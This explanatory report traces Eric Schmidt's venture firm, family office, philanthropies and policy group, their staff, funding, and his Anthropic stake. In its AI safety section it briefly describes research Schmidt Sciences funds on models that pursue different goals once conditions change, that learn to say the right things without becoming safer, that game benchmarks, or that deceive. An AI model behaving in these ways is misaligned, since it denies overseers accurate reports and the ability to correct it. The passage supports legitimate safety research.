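# Innovation Endeavors and Eric Schmidt's AI philanthropy and policy organizations

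## What are Schmidt's organizations, and who pays for and runs each?

Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011 and now runs the rocket company Relativity Space, according to the Broad Institute's *Eric E. Schmidt*. He has also founded and largely paid for organizations that invest in technology, fund research and advise the US government on artificial intelligence (AI).

Five of Schmidt's organizations are relevant to this report. Innovation Endeavors is a venture capital firm, which buys stakes in young companies in the hope that a few become very valuable. Hillspire manages the wealth of Schmidt and his wife, Wendy. Schmidt Futures and Schmidt Sciences are philanthropies, the first focused on talented people and the second on scientific research. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) writes policy recommendations on AI and national security. The couple also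 have other charities, including an ocean research institute and an older family foundation, but those work mostly on the environment.

### Who may profit, and what the public can see

Schmidt's organizations take several legal forms, and an organization's form determines much about whose money is at stake and how much outsiders can find out.

A venture firm raises a fund mostly from limited partners, who are outside investors such as pension funds, universities and rich families. The firm's own partners choose which companies to invest in. They collect a yearly fee and a share of any profit, often about a fifth, and the limited partners get the rest of the profit. US law requires a fund to report that it is raising money, but the fund does not have to publicly disclose its returns or name its limited partners.

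A family office is a private company that manages one family's money. It may invest, pay the family's bills, and keep the books for its charities. Any profit belongs to the family. Since it has no outside clients, regulators mostly leave it alone, and the public usually hears of it only when the family owns a large stake in a publicly traded company.

A nonprofit has no owners who can take money out. The nonprofits in this group are 501(c)(3) organizations, named for the section of the US tax code that exempts charities from income tax. A private foundation is a 501(c)(3) that usually gets its money from a single family or company. It can pay salaries and invest its endowment, but any gains have to serve its charitable purposes. Each year it files a public return listing its assets, officers and grants.

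The limited liability company, or LLC, is the hardest of the four forms to interpret, because who profits and what the public learns depend on who owns it. An LLC owned by a wealthy couple can both make grants and buy shares, keep whatever it earns, and never disclose who received the grants. If a charity owns all of it, the LLC normally has to follow the charity's rules, and its earnings stay with the charity. Schmidt's philanthropy has used both kinds, in one case under the same public name.

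Any of these entities can be an investment vehicle, a legal body through which Schmidt's money is invested, such as a venture fund or a foundation's endowment. The table lists the five organizations. "The Fund" refers to the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, a private foundation and the parent of the charitable organizations.

| Body and founding year | Legal form | Money | Head | Purpose |
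|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation Endeavors (2010) | Venture capital firm | Limited partners | Four founding partners, including Dror Berman and Schmidt | Invest in young technology companies for profit |
| Hillspire (no public founding date) | Family office, an LLC | The Schmidts' own wealth | Schmidt, as co-manager | Manage the couple's business and charitable affairs |
| Schmidt Futures (2017) | Philanthropic initiative that an LLC operates | The Schmidts, in recent years through the Fund | Elizabeth Young McNally and Stuart Feldman as of 2023 | Find and support talented people |
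| SCSP (2021) | Nonprofit subsidiary of the Fund | The Schmidts, through the Fund | Schmidt as chair, Ylli Bajraktari as chief executive | Recommend US policy on AI and other technologies |
| Schmidt Sciences (2024) | Nonprofit LLC, subsidiary of the Fund | The Schmidts, through the Fund | Stuart Feldman | Fund scientific research |

### The firm and the family office

Schmidt and Dror Berman founded Innovation Endeavors, which has its headquarters in Silicon Valley. The firm is small, with 20 people on its *Our Team* page in June 2026. Four have the title of founding partner: Berman, Schmidt, Scott Brady and Rick Scanlon. Harpinder Singh and Davis Treybig are general partners, a title usually given to people who lead a firm's investing. These titles don't show how involved Schmidt is in choosing companies. The page also lists a head of investor relations, Lara Woo. A firm has little need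 for that job unless it has outside investors, so Schmidt is probably not the only one funding the firm.

Much less is public about Hillspire. According to PipelineRoad's *Hillspire*, an entry in a commercial directory of investors, the office is in Menlo Park, California, does not disclose its assets, and had no usable website in November 2026. It also supports more than 700 employees, according to the same entry, though that figure is best treated as rough because it comes from a trade site. The office seems to handle much more than a share portfolio. According to UCLA Samueli's *Dean's Corporate Advisory Board Member*, its chief technology officer, Jonathan Zhukovsky, works on systems for manufacturing, supply chains and finance, some of them subject to US arms-export rules.

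A 2025 securities filing on the Schmidts' shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, shows most clearly how Hillspire fits in. In the filing, as reproduced in PortfolioSavvy's *Eric E. Schmidt*, nine holders jointly report about 48.8 million shares. They include Schmidt himself, a family trust, three charities, and companies that Hillspire manages, such as Special Strategies II, LLC. Schmidt signed for the trust as co-trustee, for the Fund as its president, and for the Special Strategies companies on Hillspire's behalf. According to PipelineRoad, all nine holders give the same Menlo Park address.

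The Schmidt family's private wealth and its charities share an office and a signatory. This is ordinary for a family office, which administers both, and it does not mean that money moves between the charities and the private investments. "Schmidt's money" can therefore refer to several pools of money, each with its own rules about who may benefit.

### The Fund

The Fund is the largest charity in this group by assets. It had $1.59 billion in assets in 2024, took in $407 million and spent $313 million, according to ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation*, which republishes data from nonprofits' yearly tax returns. In mid-2025, it held about 2.8 million shares of Alphabet stock. Alphabet's *Schedule 13G*, an earlier filing, already listed Schmidt as the Fund's president and a member of its board.

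Schmidt Sciences, SCSP and the current operator of Schmidt Futures are all subsidiaries of the Fund. A subsidiary that shares its parent's tax status generally reports through the parent's return. The Fund's headline figures do not separate spending on policy work from spending on telescopes or AI research.

### From a government commission to SCSP

SCSP took up the work of a public body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Congress set up the commission to advise on AI and national security, and Schmidt chaired it from 2018. It produced a 756-page report and closed on 1 October 2021. Schmidt announced SCSP four days later. Amanda Miller reported that month on Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation* page that he was committing his own money so that the commission's team could carry on.

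SCSP inherited leaders as well as its mission from NSCAI. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became SCSP's chief executive, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense who had been Schmidt's deputy at NSCAI, joined its board. SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) lists three other board members: Michèle Flournoy and Nadia Schadlow, who had held senior security posts under Democratic and Republican presidents respectively, and Mac Thornberry, a Republican former chair of the House Armed Services Committee. Schmidt said he modeled SCSP on a private study group that Nelson Rockefeller, also a wealthy man, launched in 1956 to set out a national strategy. Henry Kissinger, the future secretary of state, directed it.

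More than a dozen of the commission's staff followed Bajraktari to SCSP. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Expanding Influence Apparatus*, a critical investigation by a watchdog group, counted at least 13 besides him in 2022. In December 2025, four years after the launch, 14 of the 23 biographies in SCSP's own staff section mentioned earlier work at NSCAI. The Tech Transparency Project also says the group that moved was most of the commission's staff, which may well be right, but it gives no total for comparison.

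Several senior NSCAI staff took similar jobs at SCSP. Michael Gable, NSCAI's chief of staff, is now SCSP's chief operating officer. He had earlier been director of operations for the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel that Schmidt also led, so he has worked for three bodies under Schmidt. NSCAI's general counsel became SCSP's legal director, its communications director runs SCSP's communications, and its director of operations is now SCSP's chief of staff. PJ Maykish, SCSP's vice president for strategy, spent part of 2021 at the White House's National Security Council between working for NSCAI and SCSP.

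The funding and the duty of openness did change from NSCAI to SCSP. Taxpayers funded NSCAI, and it was subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires outside panels advising the government to hold open meetings and release their records. Angela Ponmakha, now SCSP's chief of staff, was responsible for NSCAI's compliance. SCSP has no equivalent duty because it is a private organization that gives advice on its own behalf.

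SCSP's exact legal status is somewhat unclear. Its launch announcement describes it as a private foundation and a subsidiary of the "Schmidt Innovation Fund", apparently a short name for the Fund. Tech Transparency Project found no nonprofit registration for SCSP in the public databases of the IRS or Virginia, most likely because a subsidiary can operate under its parent's registration. Deep Tech Week's *Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP)*, a 2026 directory entry, names a different parent, an "Operating Foundation" in the Schmidts' name, but still lists the Fund as the source of money. In either case, SCSP is a charitable organization funded by the Schmidts.

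SCSP remains active, with Schmidt as chair and the same four advisers it started with. In 2026 it was recruiting for the International Strategy Forum, a year-long fellowship for people aged 25 to 35. The forum became part of SCSP in 2024, according to Bajraktari's *Applications Now Open*. It previously belonged to Schmidt Futures.

### How Schmidt Futures shrank and Schmidt Sciences grew

That transfer was part of a larger breakup. Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Futures in 2017, according to *Eric Schmidt, SCSP Chair* (2023), a biography for a congressional hearing. The Milken Institute credits the initiative's creation to Eric Braverman, who became its chief executive after directing the Schmidts' family office and overseeing their philanthropy.

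Schmidt Futures supported both commercial and charitable efforts through "gifts, grants, investments and startup activity", according to a 2019 press release from the Schmidt Ocean Institute. A privately held LLC can combine these more easily than an ordinary charity can. In 2022 a Delaware company named Futures Action Network, LLC operated Schmidt Futures, and Tech Transparency Project pointed out that the company did not have to disclose its grantees to the tax authorities. Schmidt Futures' past activities drew on both "charitable and non-charitable capital", according to its *Frequently asked questions*.

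By 2022, Schmidt Futures' programs included a residency for social entrepreneurs and Rise, a scholarship program for teenagers. Schmidt Futures (2022) presented Rise as the anchor of a $1 billion commitment to finding talent. Inside Philanthropy reported in *Risk Capital in Action* that Schmidt Futures also launched AI2050, a program of grants to AI researchers, in February 2022.

The breakup began in August 2023. Braverman left to start his own charitable venture, Telescope, with seed money from the Schmidts, according to Axios' *First look* (2023). Elizabeth Young McNally, who ran the talent programs, and Stuart Feldman, the chief scientist, took over as joint chief executives. On 3 October the couple announced a new phase "with more focused teams and organizations" in Schmidt Futures' *An Update From our Founders* (2023).

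The science half became Schmidt Sciences, which the founders introduced as a new charity that had "evolved from the core science work" of Schmidt Futures. It looks much more like a department that became independent than a foundation started from nothing. Feldman led it at the start and was still its president when its *2025 Impact Report* came out. Programs moved with him. AI2050 is now a Schmidt Sciences program, and Schmidt Sciences named 28 new fellows under it in October 2026. Daniel Lee created and led programs at both organizations, including a fellowship for using AI in science and a network of climate modelers, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Daniel Lee* page.

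Schmidt Sciences' legal status is also clearer than that of the old Schmidt Futures. Schmidt Sciences' *FAQs* describes it as a 501(c)(3) nonprofit and a subsidiary of the Fund. It has five centers: AI and advanced computing, astrophysics and space, biosciences, climate, and science systems. Mark Greaves, who previously managed AI research for the US government at a national laboratory, heads the AI center, according to his Schmidt Sciences biography, *Mark Greaves*.

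Schmidt Futures' talent programs went to different organizations. The International Strategy Forum was still a Schmidt Futures program in February 2023, when it named 117 fellows (Schmidt Futures, *117 rising leaders from North America, Africa, Asia, and Europe announced*, 2023). About a year later, it was part of SCSP. In September 2024, Rise (2024) described itself as one of the Schmidts' own philanthropic initiatives, in partnership with the Rhodes Trust, which had helped run it from the beginning.

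Schmidt Futures is now a modest operation. By its own description, as of May 2024, it supports projects that join talent and technology, each on a "specific, finite" problem with links to the Schmidts' other philanthropy, and it takes proposals by invitation only. Schmidt Futures Projects, LLC, a subsidiary of the Fund, now operates it. The name once referred to a company that could invest for private profit and now refers to a charity's subsidiary, so a statement about "Schmidt Futures" in 2021 may not apply today.

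It is unclear whether Schmidt Futures still starts new projects as of late 2026. In December 2026, Schmidt's website listed Innovation Endeavors, SCSP and Schmidt Sciences among his initiatives, but not Schmidt Futures. However, it also omitted Hillspire, which is clearly still in business.

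## How is Innovation Endeavors tied to the other organizations?

Schmidt is the only documented personal link between Innovation Endeavors and his philanthropies and policy work. He is a founding partner of the firm, president of the Fund and chair of SCSP. The firm's money comes from dozens of investors, and it is unclear whether they include any of Schmidt's charities. His most valuable known AI investment, a stake in Anthropic, appears to be his own and not the firm's.

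### Schmidt's role at the firm

Schmidt's biography on the Innovation Endeavors website, *Eric Schmidt*, gives his title as "Founding Partner and General Partner". "General Partner" matters more, because general partners usually lead the investing and split the managers' share of the profit, while a founding partner may do neither.

However, the biography may be out of date. It mentions Schmidt Futures and SCSP but not Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt founded in 2024, or his job running Relativity Space. The June 2026 team page lists him only as a founding partner.

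The partners make investment decisions together, according to F4 Fund's profile of the firm, though this third-party profile doesn't specify whether every partner has a vote. Berman led the investments in Uber, the lender SoFi, and the biotech company Zymergen, according to The Org's *Dror Berman*. FINTRX's *Innovation Endeavors III Advisers LLC*, a database profile of a company that manages money for the firm's funds, lists Berman, Brady and Scanlon as contacts, but not Schmidt. This is weak evidence of who has power, but it is consistent with people other than Schmidt running the firm from day to day.

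Schmidt probably has some say over investments and a share of the profits, but how much of each is not public. It is also unclear whether he could veto a deal.

### Do other people work for both?

The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation's *Form 990-PF* (2022) lists the Fund's nine officers and directors and its five highest-paid other employees for 2021. They include Bajraktari and Gable of SCSP, and Braverman, who then ran Schmidt Futures. Of these 14 people, only Schmidt is also on the firm's 2026 team page. The two lists are more than four years apart and leave out junior staff, so this comparison could easily miss someone who moved between the organizations.

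The firm seems to recruit mostly from business and other investors. Its finance chief, Rebecca Lucia, came from the venture firm 5AM Ventures, and Tomás Álvarez Belón from another investor, Collaborative Fund, according to Innovation Endeavors' *Team growth and promotions*. Josh Berglund served in a US Army special operations unit and ran an office for the investment company Prospect Capital. He is also a general partner at Rsquared, a separate venture fund focused on "national resilience", according to Innovation Endeavors' *Josh Berglund*. None of these employers is a Schmidt organization, but these three are a small part of a 20-person team, and someone else on it may have worked for Schmidt Futures or NSCAI.

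Even so, the contrast with SCSP is large, since more than a dozen people moved there from NSCAI. America's Frontier Fund, a nonprofit that invests in technology it considers important to US security, also has much closer staff ties to Schmidt's other work than Innovation Endeavors does. Jordan Blashek of Schmidt Futures incorporated it in September 2021, and Gilman Louie, who had served with Schmidt on NSCAI, became its president, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act*. Michèle Flournoy sat on both its board and SCSP's. A press release that the nonprofit later took down included Schmidt in a list of its directors and "anchor funders".

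America's Frontier Fund also raises money from others. In February 2023 it told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it was starting a fund with an initial target of $500 million. New Mexico's state investment council had already approved $100 million for it. Tech Transparency Project is a critic of Schmidt, but much of its account rests on public filings and records. The account is good evidence that people from his philanthropic and policy work have gone into investing, though at America's Frontier Fund rather than Innovation Endeavors.

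### Whose money is in the firm's funds?

The firm has raised about $1.46 billion for its last three known funds. According to SEC data on CapEdge, the third had raised $333.5 million from 69 investors by May 2018, and the fourth had raised $500 million from 86 investors by October 2021. The fifth closed at $630 million in January 2024, according to *Innovation Endeavors Closes $630 Million Fund V* (2024), an announcement by Cooley, the law firm that advised on it. It was then the firm's largest fund and seems to be its most recent.

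So Innovation Endeavors invests other people's money as well as Schmidt's. Altss, an investor database, also classes it as a traditional venture firm with outside limited partners, not a family office, although it describes Schmidt's wealth as central to the firm's founding.

The number of investors doesn't show how much each one put in, so Schmidt may have supplied a large part of the third or fourth fund, a small part, or nothing. Both funds had a minimum investment of $5 million, but there were evidently exceptions. In the third fund, 69 investments of $5 million would have come to $345 million, which is more than the fund raised. A single investor may therefore have supplied more than $75 million, or 15%, of the fourth fund, which would have been the limit if all 86 investors had met the minimum.

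One of Schmidt's charities may be a limited partner in Innovation Endeavors. In 2022 CNBC reported, in a story republished by Newsio, that Schmidt and his family foundation had partly financed venture firms that invested in AI. Foundations commonly make such investments because they need to earn a return on their endowments.

The 2021 tax return also suggests that the Fund had money in private investment funds. About three quarters of its $1.72 billion in assets was corporate stock, and $327 million was in "other" investments. The Fund also reported a gain of $31.9 million on "equity partnership investments". Many kinds of fund are partnerships, including most venture funds. The balance sheet gives only totals, so it doesn't show whether the Fund had a stake in Innovation Endeavors. Any such stake would appear in the schedules attached to the return.

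Such a stake could give Schmidt a conflict of interest. As president of the Fund, he helps oversee the charity's money, and as a partner in the firm, he might earn part of the fees and profits from managing it. US law restricts dealings between a private foundation and its insiders to prevent such conflicts. In the return, the Fund reported paying insiders and exchanging services with them, and stated that all of this fell within the legal exceptions.

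The return does list payments to Schmidt's other private companies. In 2021 the Fund paid Hillspire, his family office, about $2.4 million for legal, technical, investment and accounting services. It also paid $11 million to Futures Action Network, the company that then operated Schmidt Futures, for advice on grants. The evidence therefore shows a financial tie between the charities and the family office, but not between the charities and Innovation Endeavors.

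### Who owns the Anthropic stake?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $124 million in May 2021 in its Series A, an early funding round. Anthropic (2021) listed Schmidt among the investors, with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led the round, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The list did not name Innovation Endeavors, but it ended with "and others".

In October 2026, Bloomberg reported that Schmidt had invested tens of millions of dollars in Anthropic and owned about 1% of it. The story, which The Straits Times ran as *Eric Schmidt’s Anthropic stake set for huge windfall* (2026), relied on unnamed sources, and both Schmidt and Anthropic declined to comment. His original share was probably larger, because Anthropic was valued at $461 million in 2021, when even $20 million would have bought about 4%. Anthropic has issued many new shares since then, which shrinks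 early investors' percentage, and Schmidt may also have sold some of his shares.

A 1% stake in Anthropic was worth nearly $10 billion at the company's May 2026 funding round valuation of $965 billion. Anthropic has since gone public, selling shares at $83 each, and they began trading on 19 November, according to Anthropic (2026). The company was valued at $1.5 trillion when it entered the market, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026). That would put the stake at about $15 billion, or a little less, since the offering created new shares.

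On the first day of trading, Anthropic's share price briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The price fell as low as $73.85 the following week and then closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). At that price, 1% of the company would be worth roughly $19 billion.

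Anthropic did not name the existing shareholders who sold shares in the offering, so Schmidt could have been one of them. Together they sold just under $2 billion worth, so even if he had been the only seller, he would have kept most of a stake this size.

The evidence that the firm took part is weak. StartupIntros' *Series A funding round for Anthropic raising $120M in May 2021* (2021), a deal database entry, lists both Schmidt and Innovation Endeavors as investors and gives the size of the round as $120 million, not $124 million. Databases can easily credit a well-known investor's personal deal to his firm, so Anthropic's announcement deserves more weight.

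Other evidence suggests that Schmidt invested personally. *Eric Schmidt’s path to a $20 billion Anthropic windfall* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, through Cami Clark, who later married Amodei, and that he visited the couple in 2018. Bloomberg's story also distinguishes "his bet" on Anthropic from "Innovation Endeavors' own early bet" on Uber in 2011. The firm may have been a small investor that Anthropic included under "others", but Schmidt most likely invested on his own account. It is not public whether he did so in his own name, through Hillspire or through another private company.

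If so, one personal investment is now worth about 13 times what the firm raised for its last three funds combined. The comparison is rough, because the firm's holdings may be worth far more than it invested in them. Still, the firm's portfolio is a poor guide to how much Schmidt stands to gain from AI.

### Which vehicle made which investment?

News reports describe Anthropic and other companies as Schmidt's investments. The table groups AI companies, and some makers of the chips AI depends on, by investment vehicle. The entries from Tech Transparency Project date from 2023, so some of those holdings may have changed.

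| Vehicle | Companies | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation Endeavors | Inception, AlphaSense, Gatik, Viz.ai, Eikon Therapeutics, Weave Bio, BigHat Biosciences, Tetrix | The firm's website, Fierce Biotech, Fortune |
| Schmidt personally, exact entity not public | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Steel Perlot, a company Schmidt chaired | Ingonyama (chips) | Tech Transparency Project |
| Tomorrow Ventures, another investment firm he founded | Navitas Semiconductor (chips) | Tech Transparency Project |
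| Schmidt Family Foundation | Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and other chip makers | Tech Transparency Project |
| Not identified | Mistral AI, Reflection AI, World Labs | The Straits Times |

The evidence for the firm's investments is strong because most of them come from its own list of companies. Its website features Inception, which builds language models with diffusion, a technique best known from image generators. These models refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it one word at a time. Inception raised $50 million in 2025, according to VCBacked's *Innovation Endeavors Portfolio Companies* (2026). That appears to be the total for the round, not the firm's share.

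Most of the firm's other AI companies apply the technology to a particular industry. AlphaSense makes a search tool for business research, Gatik runs self-driving trucks on short delivery routes, and Viz.ai analyzes medical scans. Eikon Therapeutics looks for new drugs by using high-resolution microscopes to watch proteins move inside living cells. Weave Bio helps drug companies prepare documents for regulators. Fierce Biotech's *Ex-Google CEO's early-stage fund adds $630M with new biotech bets at forefront* also lists BigHat Biosciences, which designs antibodies. In June 2026 the firm co-led a $15 million round for Tetrix, which makes AI tools for people who invest in private funds, according to Fortune (2026).

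Mistral AI and Reflection AI develop language models, and World Labs builds models of three-dimensional space. The Straits Times lists all three among Schmidt's investments without identifying the investment vehicle. The same story describes him as investing through Tomorrow Ventures, Innovation Endeavors and Hillspire, so any of these, or Schmidt personally, could have made the investments. SandboxAQ, which works on AI and quantum technology, and Rebellion Defense, which makes military software, are also often linked to Schmidt, but that link alone doesn't establish who invested in either company.

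Who profits from an investment depends on whether Schmidt, the firm or a foundation made it. Suppose an investment earns $100 million in profit. If Schmidt invested his own money, he gets the whole profit, before tax. If the firm invested and its managers' share is a fifth, about $80 million goes to the limited partners and $20 million to the firm's partners. Schmidt then gets part of the $20 million, and part of the $80 million if he is also a limited partner. If a foundation invested, the profit has to serve charitable purposes.

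Foundations make large investments of their own. Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* reports that Schmidt's private foundation made a $17 million investment in 2019, and counts it among his connections to Chinese AI. He would not personally receive the profit from that investment, although he could still have an interest in the foundation doing well.

News reports often blur these differences. Fierce Biotech's headline credits the firm's fifth fund to the "Ex-Google CEO", even though the firm has other partners and outside investors. Published counts of Schmidt's AI investments blur them too. One count covered both Schmidt and Innovation Endeavors, according to the Sherbrooke Record, while another also included funds in which he only has a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy*. A "Schmidt-backed"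 company in these counts may be one he chose, one Berman or another partner chose, or one he doesn't know about.

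## Do the firm, the philanthropies and the policy work pursue the same goals?

Innovation Endeavors and Schmidt Sciences both fund AI for science, the use of AI to speed up research in fields such as biology and materials. They have much less in common otherwise. Schmidt Sciences also funds research on AI safety, which is not one of the firm's investment themes. Competition with China drives SCSP's work and much of Schmidt's own writing, but it is not one of the firm's themes either.

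### AI for science

Innovation Endeavors lists four investment themes on its website: software that automates specialized work, new computing technology such as chips and data systems, technology for physical industries such as energy and construction, and new ways to discover medicines and care for patients. Its AI-for-science companies, such as Eikon Therapeutics, BigHat Biosciences and Weave Bio, mostly fit the health theme.

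All of these companies have to make money eventually. A venture fund usually aims to pay back its limited partners within about ten years, so its companies need to go public or find a buyer in that time. A scientific result that anyone can use for free is worth little to such a fund, even if it is important.

Schmidt Sciences can pay for results like that. In 2026 it invited proposals for a pilot program that uses AI to predict how materials and molecules behave. A perfect crystal is relatively easy to simulate, but real materials have flaws, impurities and boundaries between layers, and these often determine whether a battery or a chip works. The pilot is meant to test whether AI can predict such effects reliably. If it can, a "significantly larger, multi-year investment" may follow, according to Oregon State University's *2026 AI for Actionable Matter Modelling RFP*. Venture firms also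 often start with a small investment and add more later, but here nobody gets a share of the profits.

Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 fellowships cover much more than science. Schmidt conceived the program with James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, and the two still chair it. Fellows imagine a future in which AI has been very good for society, and work on the problems that people must have solved to get there (Moore and Halpern, *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows*, 2026).

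The 28 fellows for 2026 will share up to $16 million over three years, according to Kohlhaas's *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* (2026). That averages up to about $570,000 each, although the six senior fellows may well get more than the 22 early-career ones. The previous year's group of 28 received $18 million and brought the total to 99 fellows, according to The American Bazaar.

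Several of the new projects are about AI for science. Akari Asai at Carnegie Mellon is studying how AI agents can use scientific papers and laboratory tools, and how they can judge whether the evidence supports a claim. Bernhard Schölkopf, who directs a Max Planck institute in Germany, wants to build models that learn cause and effect by acting and experimenting, according to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist at MIT, is working on ways to turn patterns that AI detects into theories people can test.

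One project is close to the firm's own investments. Chris Maddison's fellowship supports work on the shortage of data in drug discovery, according to the University of Toronto's *Chris Maddison awarded AI2050 fellowship to address data scarcity in drug discovery*. Companies like BigHat presumably face the same shortage, so a good public solution could help them and all their competitors.

Schmidt Sciences also funds AI work that would make little sense for a venture firm. According to its *News and Updates*, it awarded $11 million in December 2025 to bring AI to humanities research, and over $3 million in January 2026 to study AI's effect on jobs. It gave another $10 million to AI and the humanities in October 2026. Schmidt Sciences and the firm overlap in biology and medicine, but Schmidt Sciences is not the firm's research department.

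#### Do the grants and the investments ever meet?

Some researchers who receive Schmidt grants also start companies. In 2023, Schmidt Futures, which then ran AI2050, named the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li a senior fellow. She later co-founded World Labs. *Schmidt Sciences to Award $12 Million to Advance Research on Beneficial AI*, in a University of Pennsylvania copy, mentions the company among the fellows' achievements, and The Straits Times lists it among Schmidt's investments.

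Schmidt's charity supported Li's academic research through AI2050, and he or one of his investment vehicles seems to have invested in her company. It is unclear whether Innovation Endeavors was the investor. This does not show that the grant paid for the company's technology. Li is one of the best-known people in AI, so an investor would hardly have needed a fellowship program to find her.

The firm's own companies could have similar links. Inception grew out of university research on diffusion models, and AI2050 supports many academics in similar fields. A shared founder would be weaker evidence than a shared project. To show that the charity had done the firm's early research for it, one would need to find a grant that paid for a specific invention that a company then used.

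#### Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic

Anthropic's AI for Science program, which started in May 2025, gives researchers free credits for using its Claude models. In October 2026, Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) announced 20 partners, including foundations, institutions and research groups. Schmidt Sciences lists the announcement among its own AI news, so it is probably one of the partners. Its contribution is unclear, but it might pass credits on to its grantees, help choose the projects, or add its own money.

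Schmidt reportedly owns about 1% of Anthropic, and the stake seems to be his own. If a charity he co-founded encourages scientists to use Claude, some of them may become paying customers. The effect on the value of his stake would surely be tiny, and free credits are useful to researchers. But this is a clearer overlap between his philanthropy and his investments than anything known about Innovation Endeavors.

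### AI safety

Schmidt Sciences announced its first AI safety grants, totaling $10 million, in February 2025. They funded 27 projects, at an average of about $370,000 each, to develop better ways to test large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. According to Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), existing safety tests were limited and university researchers lacked the resources to improve them. OpenAI provided access to its models, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, provided computing power.

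The recipients disagree about AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has warned that it could cause a catastrophe. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for the technology. Supporting both suggests that Schmidt Sciences was not trying to promote one view of the risks. A third recipient, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, sits on OpenAI's board, so the program isn't wholly independent of the industry whose products it studies.

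The $10 million that 27 projects shared in 2025 was small next to the $313 million that the Fund, Schmidt Sciences' parent, spent in 2024. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences offered larger grants through its Science of Trustworthy AI program. It invited proposals in two tiers, one of up to $1 million and the other of $1 million to more than $5 million, and said it was most interested in the larger grants.

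The 2026 program has three aims:

- **Explain why models go wrong.** A model may behave well in training and then pursue a different goal when conditions change, when someone puts it under pressure, or over a long conversation. Researchers would try to predict when this happens.
- **Measure and change what models learn.** A test is only useful if its results predict behavior outside the test. The program also wants methods that change what a model has learned, because a model can learn to say the right things without becoming safer.
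- **Oversee models that surpass people.** If nobody can check an answer directly, overseers need some indirect way to tell whether it is right. This part also covers the risks of many AI systems interacting.

Applicants who proposed a benchmark had to explain why a good score would mean that a model was safe, and why it would still mean this once developers were training models to score well. This is sensible, since a test often stops measuring what it was designed for when people optimize for it. *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, Schmidt Sciences' research agenda for the program, compares frontier AI development to "alchemy".

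A separate pilot offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for detecting and reducing deception by AI models, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings, which might reveal deception even when its answers look honest. The 2026 AI2050 fellowships also fund safety work. Andrea Bajcsy is working on robots that can predict the results of their actions and ask for help, and Sahar Abdelnabi is working on preventing AI agents from trusting each other too much.

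Schmidt Sciences has also joined larger funds. In July 2025 it became a backer of the Alignment Project, a grant program led by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Other backers included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Support for the project had reached £27 million by the time the institute announced the first 60 grants. Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic also gave money to the AI Safety Fund, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

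The Alignment Project could have given Innovation Endeavors a chance to invest in AI safety. Besides making grants, the project's organizers planned to attract venture capital for companies that sell safety tools (Schmidt Sciences, 2025). The announcement lists several partners, but Innovation Endeavors is not one of them.

None of the firm's four themes is about AI safety either. The themes include security, meaning the protection of companies' data and software from attack. Some of its companies have to make safe products, such as Gatik with its driverless trucks, but that is a different problem from understanding whether a very capable general-purpose model will do what people want. Solving the second problem is less profitable, because a better test for deception helps everyone who uses AI but its inventor can charge few of them for it. This is a good reason for a charity to pay for the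 work, and it may be enough to explain why the firm has no equivalent.

SCSP has approached AI safety through regulation. In 2023 it and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory published a framework to help officials decide which uses of AI deserve their attention. Officials would estimate the likelihood and size of each use's harms and benefits, then focus on the uses with the most at stake. The framework could be useful to regulators, but they would still need technical tests like those Schmidt Sciences is paying for to learn how a model behaves.

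### Competition with China

SCSP focuses mainly on how the United States can stay ahead of China in technology. This focus comes from NSCAI, which warned in its final report in March 2021 that China could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade, and that the US government was not prepared for this.

Schmidt and his deputy, Robert Work, introduced the report with a letter that asked for $40 billion to expand federal AI research. They called this "a modest down payment" and expected the government to spend hundreds of billions of dollars in the coming years. The commission wanted Congress to double non-defense spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

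The case for public money was roughly that falling behind in AI would harm both the economy and the armed forces. Its supporters also argued that companies would pay for research that led to products but not for enough basic research, and that university researchers could no longer afford the computing power the best work required. Finally, they argued that the United States depended on Taiwan for its most advanced chips, and that a conflict with China could cut off the supply.

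The commission therefore recommended shared computing for researchers, subsidies for chip factories, easier immigration for skilled scientists, and tighter controls on exporting chipmaking equipment to China. It wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. It opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons because no one could verify that other countries were complying, but it wanted the United States, China and Russia to affirm that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons. Congress later adopted some of the commission's other proposals.

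The argument that the leading American AI developers needed federal research money to keep going now looks weak, because private companies spend far more than $40 billion a year on AI. The argument for funding basic research and universities is stronger, since most of the private money goes to data centers and commercial models.

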